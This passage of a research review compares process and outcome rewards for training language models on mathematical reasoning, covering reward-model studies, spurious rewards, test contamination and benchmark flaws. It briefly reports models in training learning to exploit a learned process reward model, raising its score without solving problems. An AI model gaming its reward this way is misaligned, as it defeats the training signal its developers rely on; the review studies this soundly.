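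Lightman and colleagues did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, so 78.2% is the accuracy of a system that writes 1,860 solutions for each problem and keeps one. This is easy to miss because their abstract describes process supervision as better "for training models to solve problems".

### Two confounds and a simulated annotator

Lightman and colleagues give two reasons to be cautious about the large-scale gap. First, the reward models learned from different solutions. The ORM was trained on 100 random samples per problem. The PRM's training set was about a tenth of that size and consisted mostly of solutions that an earlier PRM had rated highly despite their wrong final answers. Only 14% of the labelled solutions ended in a correct answer. The smaller set should have hurt the PRM and the selection should have helped it, so the net effect is hard to guess.

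The other confound is that labels from an answer key depend only on the final answer, so they train the ORM to reward bad steps that happen to reach the right answer. It is debatable whether this should count against outcome supervision, because the size of the problem depends on how easily a wrong method can produce a right answer in a given subject.

Repeating the study with fresh human labels would have cost too much, so Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM as a simulated annotator for much smaller models, pretrained with about 200 times less compute. They sampled up to 200 solutions per problem from a small model and trained three small reward models on the same solutions. They trained a PRM on the large PRM's step labels, up to the first step it marked wrong. They trained one ORM on a single label per solution, "correct" only if the large PRM marked every step correct, and another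 ORM on labels from the answer key.

The small PRM selected right answers most often at every size of training set. With 200 solutions per problem, the ORM that learned from the large PRM came second and the one that learned from the answer key came last. The difference between the two ORMs shows the harm done by lucky right answers, and the PRM's lead over the better ORM shows the value of knowing where the first mistake is. Step labels therefore kept their advantage when the training solutions were the same. The large PRM made mistakes, but the final grading used the answer key, so a reward model could not score well merely by copying them.

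Lightman and colleagues explain the advantage by credit assignment, which means working out which part of a solution is at fault. Nearly every sampled solution to a hard problem contains an error, so labelling a solution "wrong" gives little information compared with locating its first error. They also think the earlier tie was due to scale. In their small-scale experiment, a few step labels gave similar accuracy to many outcome labels, which was roughly the situation of Uesato and colleagues.

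### Step labels made from final answers

Human step labels are expensive, and most later work has tried to do without them. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had a language model finish each partial solution eight times and checked the answers. A step gets the label 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer and 0 if none does. They also describe a softer label, the share of continuations that succeed.

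This label measures where a step can lead, which is different from whether the step is valid. The instruction to cancel the sixes in 16/64 would probably get a 1, because its obvious continuation is 1/4. Plain errors can pass too. If one continuation in ten repairs a mistake, the chance that at least one of eight does so is

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%

*Math-Shepherd* thus gives feedback at every step, as a process reward does, but all of its information about correctness comes from the answer key.

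Three models of 34 to 70 billion parameters each wrote 256 solutions per problem. The PRM still gave higher accuracy than an ORM, by 0.7 to 1.4 points on GSM8K and by 1.7 to 4.1 points on the 500 MATH problems. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that the gap is wider on MATH because its solutions need more steps.

They also trained models on the rewards, which the OpenAI study had not done. They used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that predates GRPO. The figures here are for a single answer per problem, with no selection among several.

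| Model | Reward | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | None (fine-tuning only) | 66.6 | 19.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B | ORM | 70.8 | 20.8 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Automatic PRM | 73.2 | 21.6 |
| Mistral-7B | None (fine-tuning only) | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| Mistral-7B | ORM | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Automatic PRM | 84.1 | 33.0 |

The abstract reports that Mistral-7B rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K. An outcome reward model (ORM) alone accounts for 3.9 of those 6.2 points, and switching from outcome to step rewards adds the other 2.3. Across the four pairs of results, the process reward model (PRM) scores 0.8 to 2.4 points higher than the ORM, but none of these differences reaches two standard errors when the scores are treated as coming from separate samples.

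A year later, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) refined the automatic labels in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* and used the resulting PRM to choose the best of 16 solutions for further fine-tuning. The same Mistral model improved from 28.6% to 32.8% on MATH, and a stronger 7-billion-parameter model from 42.8% to 44.2%. They didn't fine-tune with an ORM for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the gain depended on step labels. When they used reward models only to select solutions, an ORM did very well on GSM8K.

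### Paying for progress

Automatic PRMs had improved on ORMs by only 1 to 2% up to that point, according to Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, who thought that the PRMs were measuring the wrong thing. They proposed to reward the change that a step makes:

progress = chance of a right answer after the step − chance before it

The difference matters when a search can keep only a few partial solutions. In one of the paper's examples, a step from a promising position lowers the chance of success by 0.05, and a step from a weaker position raises it by 0.20. A search that ranks steps by the chance of success after each one keeps the first step and discards the second.

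Another model, which Setlur and colleagues call the prover, estimates these chances by finishing the partial solutions. If the prover is the model being trained, the extra reward adds no information, because standard policy-gradient methods already compare the result of each step with the model's average result from the same point. If the prover is very strong or very weak, nearly every step scores about zero, because the prover can succeed from almost any point or fails from almost any point. Useful provers are of intermediate strength, and some are weaker than the model they help to train.

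Setlur and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They report over 8% higher accuracy than an ORM in test-time search, and over 6% higher accuracy in reinforcement learning, where their method also needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples. These gains are larger than those in *Math-Shepherd*, but neither comparison isolates the effect of the kind of reward. In the search experiment, the progress scores guided the solution step by step, while the ORM ranked complete solutions, so the search procedure differed too. In reinforcement learning, the progress reward was added to the outcome reward, so the result supports combining the two but doesn't show how progress rewards would perform alone.

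Setlur and colleagues say they aim for more right answers. They reject the usual view that a process reward should measure whether a step is mathematically correct, because a model may need repetitive or even incorrect steps to find an answer. Higher accuracy from their method therefore gives no reason to expect sounder reasoning traces.

### Is outcome feedback harder to learn from?

The credit-assignment argument suggests that outcome feedback must need much more data. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions it does not. Suppose a learner sees many attempts at a task, each with only a total reward. The learner can look for step rewards whose sums best match those totals, by least squares, and then treat the result as if someone had labelled the steps. Their main theorem limits the error this causes in estimating how well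 a new model would do:

error ≲ H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R| ÷ δ) ÷ n)

Here H is the number of steps, n the number of attempts, |R| the number of candidate reward functions and δ the probability that the bound fails. The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio of how often the new model takes an action in some situation to how often the attempts in the data took that action there.

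The theorem assumes that the attempts are independent samples from one model, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that C is finite. It also assumes that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards and that what happens next depends only on the current situation and action.

The theorem's dependence on coverage is surprising. If the new model takes a certain action twice as often as the old one at each of ten steps, it produces the whole sequence 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as often. In earlier analyses of outcome feedback, the bounds grew with that factor of 1,024. The theorem's bound grows only with the factor of 2 at each step, along with the power of H, provided that different histories can lead to the same situation.

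For a language model they usually can't, because the situation is all the text written so far. Jia and colleagues concede this when they apply their result to a method of training on human preferences, noting that if each token is an action, coverage of single steps becomes essentially the same as coverage of whole sequences. The 2 then goes back to 1,024, and the guarantee may be too weak to be of much use for reasoning traces.

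The labels that Lightman and colleagues collected also don't satisfy the assumption that the outcome reward is the sum of the step rewards. In the fraction example, the solution that cancels digits has step rewards of 0 and 0 but an outcome reward of 1. The solution that starts correctly and then divides 64 by 16 to get 3 has step rewards of 1 and 0 but an outcome reward of 0. Assigning the entire outcome reward to the last step would satisfy the assumption, but the step rewards would then contain no information about the earlier steps. The theorem is about learning to earn a given reward, and it does not show that final answers can replace judgments of whether each step is valid.

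Jia and colleagues also prove that rewarding progress, as measured by any prover, leads to the same best model as the original reward, whereas rewarding the chance of success after each step, as *Math-Shepherd*'s soft label does, can lead to a worse one. This partly supports Setlur and colleagues, but it doesn't show which prover would make training fastest, and their experiments suggest that the choice matters a great deal in practice.

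### Problems that no sample solves

One undisputed weakness of outcome rewards is that the model learns nothing from the answer key on a problem if all the solutions in a GRPO group are wrong, because every reward then equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. If the model has a 5% chance of solving a problem, all the solutions in a group of eight will be wrong 66% of the time. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got no reward on 45.6% of the MATH training problems at the start, and on 39.9% after one pass through the data.

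Their method uses a PRM only when every sample in a group is wrong. Each step then gets the sum of the PRM scores from that step onwards, measured against the group average. For groups with both right and wrong samples, the method is ordinary GRPO. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. The averages below are calculated from their results.

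| Reward | 1.5B, average accuracy | 7B, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only, GRPO | 24.8 | 42.0 |
| Outcome only, Dr. GRPO | 26.6 | not reported |
| PRM score only | 10.0 | 40.9 |
| Outcome, with the PRM when all samples fail | 27.8 | 43.6 |

The abstract reports that average accuracy improved by about 20% and 12%. These figures match the averages of the relative gains on each benchmark, while average accuracy itself rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. A small test can badly distort an average of relative gains. On AIME-24, a competition with 30 problems, the 7B model went from 6.67% to 10% by solving one more problem. This counts as a 50% gain and accounts for about 8 points of the 12% figure.

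The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. The small model's average lead shrinks to 1.2 points against Dr. GRPO, the variant of GRPO without its length bias, and Dr. GRPO scored higher on the 500 MATH problems (44.4% against 41.6%). Changing the outcome-only algorithm therefore recovered more than half of the average gain without a PRM.

Replacing the outcome reward with the PRM's score gave lower accuracy than plain GRPO at both sizes, and the smaller model's accuracy collapsed. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to raise the PRM's score rather than solve the problems. When they used the same score only for groups in which every sample had failed, the small model's average recovered to 26.7%. The benefit of their design therefore seems to come more from the rule for when to use the PRM than from the exact way of turning step scores into rewards.

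### Combining the rewards, and checking steps by rule

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues combine the signals differently, using the PRM to choose training examples. They train only on correct solutions whose steps have high average PRM scores and incorrect solutions whose steps have low ones. They report over 4% higher accuracy than methods that blend the two rewards into one number. Those methods also use process rewards, so the 4% is evidence about how to combine the two rewards and does not measure the gain over outcome rewards alone.

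In some tasks a program can check the steps, so no learned PRM is needed. Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, trained models to judge the risk of bias in medical studies, where published guidelines specify which questions to ask and how the answers determine the verdict. Rewarding the steps that followed those rules gave 6.5% higher F1 (a score that balances missed cases against false alarms) than rewarding the verdict alone. This compares process and outcome rewards directly, but the setting suits process rewards unusually well. The rules define the correct route to a verdict, so a model that follows them closely is unlikely to go wrong, whereas most mathematics problems have many correct routes.

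Search agents, models that look up documents over several rounds before answering, are another promising case. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, rewarded each search query, each extracted piece of evidence and the final answer. Their system outperformed Search-R1, an agent trained on outcomes, on five benchmarks, using 5,000 training examples where Search-R1 used 90,000. The saving is smaller than these counts suggest, because an example with a reward for each action carries more information, and takes more work to prepare, than one with a single answer. The result still fits the pattern in *VeriGate* that a model has little to learn from when a long task gives only one reward at the end.

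Process rewards do not always help, even when they are accurate. In the chess experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding engine-checked rewards for the reasoning did not change accuracy, which was about 54% with the move reward alone. The move reward was already informative because it distinguished slightly bad moves from terrible ones. Palandye and colleagues reported a ten-point gain from a process reward on GSM8K, but that result comes from one training run and relies on a doubtful accuracy figure. Process rewards seem to raise accuracy most when the outcome reward is rare or uninformative and the step scores are reliable. On problems that a model already solves fairly often, they add little to a reward based on the answer key. For example, the 7B model in *VeriGate* scored 92.33% on GSM8K with or without the PRM.

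### What developers report

Few developers of leading models have publicly explained their choice of reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek is an exception. It had tried both approaches, since some of the work on *Math-Shepherd* took place there. Its technical report on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, lists PRMs among the unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels are unreliable and human labels don't scale. Third, a model in training learns to exploit a learned PRM, which then needs resource-intensive retraining. DeepSeek still considered PRMs good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but judged their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning too small for the extra computation.

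Later work answers these objections only in part. Rule-based checks avoid unreliable labels where suitable rules exist, and *VeriGate* limits the opportunities to exploit the PRM. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that their method still depends on how the model divides its text into steps, which was DeepSeek's first objection. Their largest model has 7 billion parameters, against 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1, so we can't tell from their results whether the gains would justify the extra computation at that scale.

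Agrawal and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a core driver of progress in reasoning models, citing OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5. None of the studies discussed here documents a current frontier model trained with a process reward. But developers publish little about the rewards they use, so this is only weak evidence that they have abandoned process rewards.

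## How much of an accuracy gap comes from the training method?

Most of the accuracy gaps reported so far between process and outcome rewards are between one and ten percentage points. Factors unrelated to the reward can produce gaps just as large: how researchers sample answers from a model, the small number of test problems, what the base model learned before the experiment, and mistakes in the test itself.

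### The same models, ranked three ways

Uesato and colleagues scored their models under three decoding rules, which are ways of getting an answer from a trained model. Greedy decoding produces one solution by taking the most probable token at each step. The other two sample 96 solutions and choose the final answer either by majority vote or by a vote weighted by a reward model's scores. The table gives the percentage of final answers that were wrong.

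| Training | Greedy | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | 41.1 | 22.3 | 14.1 |
| Final answers | 36.4 | 23.8 | 16.6 |
| Worked solutions, then final answers | 35.0 | 20.2 | 14.2 |
| Worked solutions, then ORM scores | 31.2 | 17.8 | 12.7 |
| Worked solutions, then PRM scores | 34.4 | 17.6 | 12.9 |

(The 23.8% differs slightly from the 23.5% in the paper's main results.)

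With greedy decoding, the model trained on final answers beats the one trained on worked solutions by 4.7 points, or about 2.5 standard errors. It trails by 1.5 points with a majority vote and by 2.5 with a weighted vote. The weighted comparison is a little unfair because the votes were weighted by a process reward model (PRM) for one model and an outcome reward model (ORM) for the other. With an ORM for both, the error rate is 14.8% for the model trained on worked solutions and 16.6% for the one trained on final answers. None of the reversed gaps reaches two standard errors, so the safest reading is that the lead of final-answer training disappears when answers are chosen by vote.

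Majority voting cuts error by 18.8 points for the model trained on worked solutions, but by only 12.6 points for the model trained on final answers. The second gain is probably smaller because training a model on its own correct samples already makes its more frequent right answers more probable, so voting adds less.

The decoding rule also changes how much reinforcement learning appears to help. Adding reinforcement learning on final answers to the model that had learned from worked solutions lowers its error by 6.1 points with greedy decoding and by 2.1 with majority voting, but raises it by 0.1 with weighted voting. ORM and PRM training nearly tie with voting, but the ORM-trained model leads by 3.2 points (about 1.8 standard errors) with greedy decoding, so a reader who saw only greedy scores might have concluded that outcome supervision works better.

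The best of the three rules depends on how the model will be used. Greedy accuracy matters to someone who needs a quick answer, while voting suits someone with enough computing power to generate 96 solutions. But scores obtained under different rules aren't comparable, and developers' settings vary widely. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings that developers of about 20 open models used on one competition test. The limit on output length ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and the number of solutions per problem from 1 to 64. Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, ranged from 0 to 0.7. In the paper's own tests, changing only the temperature moved the same model's accuracy by up to 15 points.

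### Thirty problems and a roll of the dice

That competition test was AIME'24, the 2024 edition of an American high-school mathematics exam. It has only 30 problems, so a score of 50% has a standard error of about 9.1 percentage points from the choice of problems. Sampling adds further error, because a model can answer the same problem differently when the random seed changes. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 seeds each and saw scores vary by up to 15 points on AIME'24 and 13 points on AMC'23, which has 40 problems. They recommend averaging over at least ten seeds on tests this small. Averaging reduces the sampling error but not the error from the choice of problems, since every run uses the same problems.

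The hardware and software used for evaluation can also affect scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested models on five computing clusters with different hardware. Even averaged over several seeds, AIME'24 scores varied by up to 8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and up to 6 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. Part of this spread is probably leftover sampling error. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 6 points across seeds, five averages of ten runs each would typically span about 4.4 points on identical machines. Switching evaluation software lowered another model's score from 22.2% to 17.7%, a difference of four answers out of 90 (30 problems with three seeds each).

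Hochlehnert and colleagues retested existing models under one procedure to see which published gains were real, using ten seeds on the AIME and AMC tests and three on larger tests. Some of the models started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a small model trained to imitate the traces of DeepSeek-R1, and others from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba had specialized in mathematics. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

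| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill-1.5B (starting point)** | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B (starting point)** | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7 | 10.7 | 76.9 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |

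Hochlehnert and colleagues tested ten models trained from R1-Distill with further reinforcement learning. Two aimed mainly at shorter outputs. Of the other eight, only DeepScaleR showed what they judged to be robust, significant gains across the tests. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15%, but the new tests found no significant improvement. Hochlehnert and colleagues describe FastCuRL's gains as modest and not carrying over significantly to AIME'25. That seems strict, since its 4.7-point gain there is about 2.3 standard errors, counting only variation between seeds.

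Reinforcement learning on the Qwen base model held up better. All three methods gained 12 to 15 points on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. But LIMR and Oat-Zero gained 7 to 10 points on AIME'24 and nothing on AIME'25, which Hochlehnert and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting to older tests.

They also conclude that supervised fine-tuning generalizes better than reinforcement learning. Their evidence includes OpenThinker, which scored 26.0% on AIME'25, against 7.3% for the instruction-tuned Qwen model it started from. But OpenThinker learned from traces written by DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, so its gain reflects both the method and the teacher. The reinforcement-learning models had no new teacher to imitate.

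Choosing which model to report can also introduce chance. Uesato and colleagues ran five rounds of expert iteration and reported the model from the round with the lowest test-set error. They used a separate validation set to decide when to stop supervised fine-tuning, so only the reinforcement-learning models could benefit from a lucky test score. This bias is probably small, but it always favors reinforcement learning.

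### A coin flip as a reward

A model can also improve for reasons unrelated to what the reward measures. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO five times, changing only the rule for giving a reward of 1. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | A solution earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | its answer is correct | 29.1 |
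| Majority vote | its answer matches the model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | its answer matches a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a virtual coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin flip produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Only the remaining 7.7 points depended on the reward reflecting the right answer. A new process reward could therefore raise this model's accuracy by 20 points without teaching it anything about sound reasoning steps.

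With few exceptions, the spurious rewards did not help models from the Llama and OLMo families. They also helped Qwen less on newer problems. On AIME'24, random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points, and ground-truth rewards added 15.3. On AIME'25, which was written after the models' training data was collected, rewards other than the ground truth changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

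Shao and colleagues trace what models learn from random rewards to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can move a token's probability, typically to within 20% of its old value. Random rewards push the probability of every token up as often as down on average, but clipping blocks some of those pushes. Once a token's probability has risen past the limit, rewards no longer raise it but penalties still lower it, and once it has fallen past the limit, only rewards have an effect.

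*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a numerical example. A token with a probability of 0.85 cannot reach its upper limit of 1.02, but it can drop below its lower limit of 0.68, where clipping leaves only upward pushes. A token at 0.5 can cross either of its limits, 0.4 or 0.6, so clipping does not favor upward pushes in the same way. Over many updates, random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model was already very likely to write. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave the same steady improvement over 650 training steps, and results varied with the seed.

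For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit was writing Python code as part of a solution, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers. The answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, and those without code 28.0%. After training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6%. Shao and colleagues got much of the improvement without training by forcing the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

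During training with the ground-truth reward, the share of answers with code rose at first but later fell, while the model's accuracy without code improved. The reward therefore probably taught the model something new as well as bringing out its existing habit of using code, but the total gain of 29.1 points doesn't show how much came from each.

### Had the model seen the test?

Wu and colleagues propose another explanation, that the test problems were in Qwen2.5's original training data. To check this, they gave models only the first part of a problem. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word ("it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?") and correctly answered 7, while Llama3.1-8B wrote a different question.

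The table shows the results when the models were given the first 60% of each problem. LiveMathBench was released in May 2025, after the Qwen2.5 models.

| Model | Test | Rest of problem reproduced exactly | Correct answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

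This is strong evidence that MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data, since a model can't work out the missing end of a question by reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also exactly completed the text of 20% of the AIME'24 problems but none from AIME'25, which fits the pattern of gains that Hochlehnert and colleagues found.

Memorization is a less certain explanation for the gains from spurious rewards. Wu and colleagues tested it with RandomCalculation, a set of randomly generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have memorized. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on expressions with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards raised its score steadily, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and a reward for wrong answers quickly ruined performance. They conclude that the gains on MATH-500 came from contamination.

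However, the new problems aren't just newer than those in MATH-500. They are long calculations with decimal answers, so Wu and colleagues had to replace the usual reward of 0 or 1 with partial credit for being close. The model also had low confidence in its answers. Wu and colleagues themselves explain that clipping strengthens only outputs to which a model already gives a very high probability, so we would expect random rewards to fail on any unfamiliar and difficult task. The experiment shows that random rewards can't teach new arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether they brought out memorized answers on MATH-500, a useful habit such as writing code, or both.

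Later work has not resolved the dispute. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues for memorization and locates it in particular layers of the network. Its mechanistic tests count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. But a switch to writing code could also turn a wrong answer into a right one, so this criterion assumes part of what the tests are meant to explain.

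Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject contamination as a full explanation and report similar gains in Llama and QwQ models. They also derive bounds on the effect of clipping and argue that clipping does not provide a meaningful learning signal. They say it makes a model's outputs less varied, which sometimes accompanies higher accuracy but does not guarantee it. They cite Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent improvement from random rewards and attributed the reported gains partly to how researchers had tested the models. Shao and colleagues left the mechanism open in the first version of their paper but named clipping as the cause in a February 2026 revision. They now add that large gains on Qwen models can arise without any improvement in capability.

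Contamination may distort a comparison even when both methods start from the same model. It would cancel out if it raised both scores equally, but one method may bring out memorized answers more strongly than the other. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's MATH-500 outputs overlapped more with its original outputs after training with random rewards (0.601 on a scale from 0 to 1) than after training with correct rewards (0.555). A method that keeps a model's outputs closer to the original may thus gain more on leaked problems and less on new ones.

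### A starting score that is too low

Some of the apparent gain from spurious rewards may come from underestimating the model's accuracy before training. Shao and colleagues put the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 49.4% on MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model on the same test, using settings tuned for that model. From that baseline, the gain from correct rewards would shrink from 29.1 to 14.2 points, and the gain from random rewards from 21.4 to 6.5. The model trained on the format reward would score 1.1 points below the untrained model. These figures may understate the gains, since better settings might raise the trained models' scores too.

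The prompt probably accounts for some of the difference. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard text wrapped around each question, substantially lowers the accuracy of the base models, which had not learned to use it. They conclude that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning is adaptation to the template. Hochlehnert and colleagues found the opposite for instruction-tuned models, which did worse without a template. Giving every model the same prompt can therefore put some at a disadvantage. Even an irrelevant prompt can raise accuracy. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the work on random rewards, one improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4% over the default prompt.

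Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked at seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and checked the reported scores of the models before that training against official figures and standardized tests. Most of the papers had reported starting scores that were much too low. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when tested properly. Some of the official figures came from prompts with worked examples, which the papers hadn't used. Chandak and colleagues reply that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples in a prompt, which are easy to add.

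A low starting score inflates the gain of every method in a paper by the same amount, so it doesn't necessarily affect the gap between two methods. It does affect the gap when only one of them teaches the expected format, or when a paper compares its own trained model with a carelessly tested baseline.

### When the test is wrong

Benchmarks can also contain mistakes. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions. That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. In June 2026, the research institute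 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them.

Suppose a model truly solves a share s of the problems, and the grader rejects a share r of its correct solutions and accepts a share a of its wrong ones. Then

measured accuracy = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a

If the grader rejects the same fraction r of correct answers and accepts the same fraction a of wrong answers for two methods, the measured gap is the true gap times (1 − r − a). With r at 10% and a at 2%, a true lead of 5 points is measured as 4.4. Equal error rates this low shrink the gap but don't change which method scores higher.

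A grader can create an accuracy gap by making more mistakes with one method than with the other. If two models each solve 80% of the problems and the grader rejects 2% of one model's correct solutions and 10% of the other's, they score 78.4% and 72.0%, a 6.4-point gap that comes entirely from the grader. Outcome training could give a model this kind of advantage, because the program that computes the reward is often similar to the one that grades the test. The model is then trained to write answers in the form the grader accepts, while a model trained only on step rewards is not. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend software that recognizes equivalent expressions, so that a correct answer in an unusual form still counts.

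The 13.8-point gain from rewarding boxed answers probably isn't an example of this, because most of it seems to have come from the model writing more code. When Shao and colleagues gave the format reward only to solutions without Python code, the gain disappeared, even though solutions still needed a boxed answer to earn the reward.

Memorization can also help a model pass faulty tests. If a test case requires a detail that the task description never mentions, a model that was trained on the original solution can supply it, while a model that solves the task independently may fail.

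Differences between training methods are harder to detect on a test that has become too easy. The 7-billion-parameter version of R1-Distill scored 94.1% on MATH-500, which leaves about 30 unsolved problems. A method that solved half of them would gain only 3 points, and a few errors in the answer key could hide much of that gain.

### What has to be equal

Researchers have to hold six other things equal before they attribute an accuracy gap to the reward. The simplest is the base model. Both methods should start from the same checkpoint, and a gain found on one model family should be checked on another, as Shao and colleagues recommend.

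The training problems should match too, as should the sampled solutions when reward models are being compared. Lightman and colleagues trained their large outcome and process reward models on different solutions, so they needed a second, controlled experiment.

Labels are harder to equalize. Uesato and colleagues estimate that final answers provide 1 to 4 tokens of supervision per question, while worked solutions provide hundreds. If two methods train on the same problems, the process-based one receives far more information. Researchers could instead give both methods the same labelling budget, which would let the outcome-based one train on many more problems. Using the same problems tests what the extra labels add, while using the same budget tests whether they are worth their cost.

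Compute can differ even more. In the study by Uesato and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning ran for 70 steps of 256 examples, or about 18,000 examples in total. Expert iteration sampled 96 solutions to each of 7,118 problems in each of five rounds, or about 3.4 million solutions. The two models had nearly equal accuracy under majority voting, even though supervised fine-tuning used far more labels and expert iteration used far more compute. Using a PRM takes additional compute to train it and to score every step.

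The limit on output length must be the same in training and testing, and high enough for both methods. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that cutting solutions short lowers accuracy, by an amount that depends on the model and the test. A model trained with a reward that encourages longer traces would lose more accuracy under a tight limit, even if the reward taught it to reason better.

Both models should be tested with the same decoding rule and the same number of samples. Giving each model an equal chance to do well matters more than using identical temperatures and prompts, so Hochlehnert and colleagues advise tuning the settings for each model. The tuning should use problems outside the test. Otherwise, the model tried with more settings has more chances of a lucky score.

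## Does training on final answers make the reasoning sounder?

Training on final answers does not reliably make reasoning sounder, so higher accuracy is not a reliable sign of better reasoning. In mathematics, the two often improve together, and several studies found sounder reasoning traces after this training. But on many other tasks, accuracy rises while the traces become vaguer or stop affecting the answer. On some hard problems, most of the right answers a model finds come from poor reasoning.

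### Why sound reasoning earns more reward

When GRPO rewards only final answers, a solution that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes gets the same credit as a sound one. Wen and colleagues argue that outcome rewards still favor sound reasoning, because it leads to right answers more often and so receives more reward on average.

Their proof considers a single problem. Let c be the chance that a sampled trace is sound, α the chance that a sound trace ends in the right answer, and β the chance that an unsound trace does. (A sound trace can still end in a wrong answer, for example through a copying slip in the last line, because the proof treats the answer separately from the steps.) The model's accuracy on the problem is then

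μ = cα + (1 − c)β

and the average GRPO advantages are

sound traces: (1 − c)(α − β) ÷ σ

unsound traces: −c(α − β) ÷ σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, √(μ(1 − μ)).

The theorem assumes that α is greater than β, which Wen and colleagues call logical coherence. It also assumes that the group of samples contains both right and wrong answers and is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be stable. Under these assumptions, sound traces have a positive average advantage and unsound traces have a negative one, so training should make sound traces more probable.

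Suppose 20% of a model's traces are sound, and sound traces reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 30% of the time. Accuracy is then 42%, and the average advantage is about +0.97 for sound traces and −0.24 for unsound ones. Training therefore pushes the model towards sound reasoning, even though more than half of the right answers (24 of every 42) come from unsound traces.

### Lucky traces keep their share

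In this example, sound and unsound traces that reach the right answer have the same advantage, about +1.18. The average for unsound traces is negative only because of those with wrong answers. The theorem therefore predicts that sound traces will become more common overall, but it doesn't predict a lower trace error rate, which counts only traces with right answers.

Suppose training doubles the probability of every trace that reaches the right answer, whether or not its reasoning is sound, and lowers the probabilities of all other traces proportionally.

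| Kind of trace | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, right answer | 18% | 36% |
| Unsound, right answer | 24% | 48% |
| Sound, wrong answer | 2% | 0.6% |
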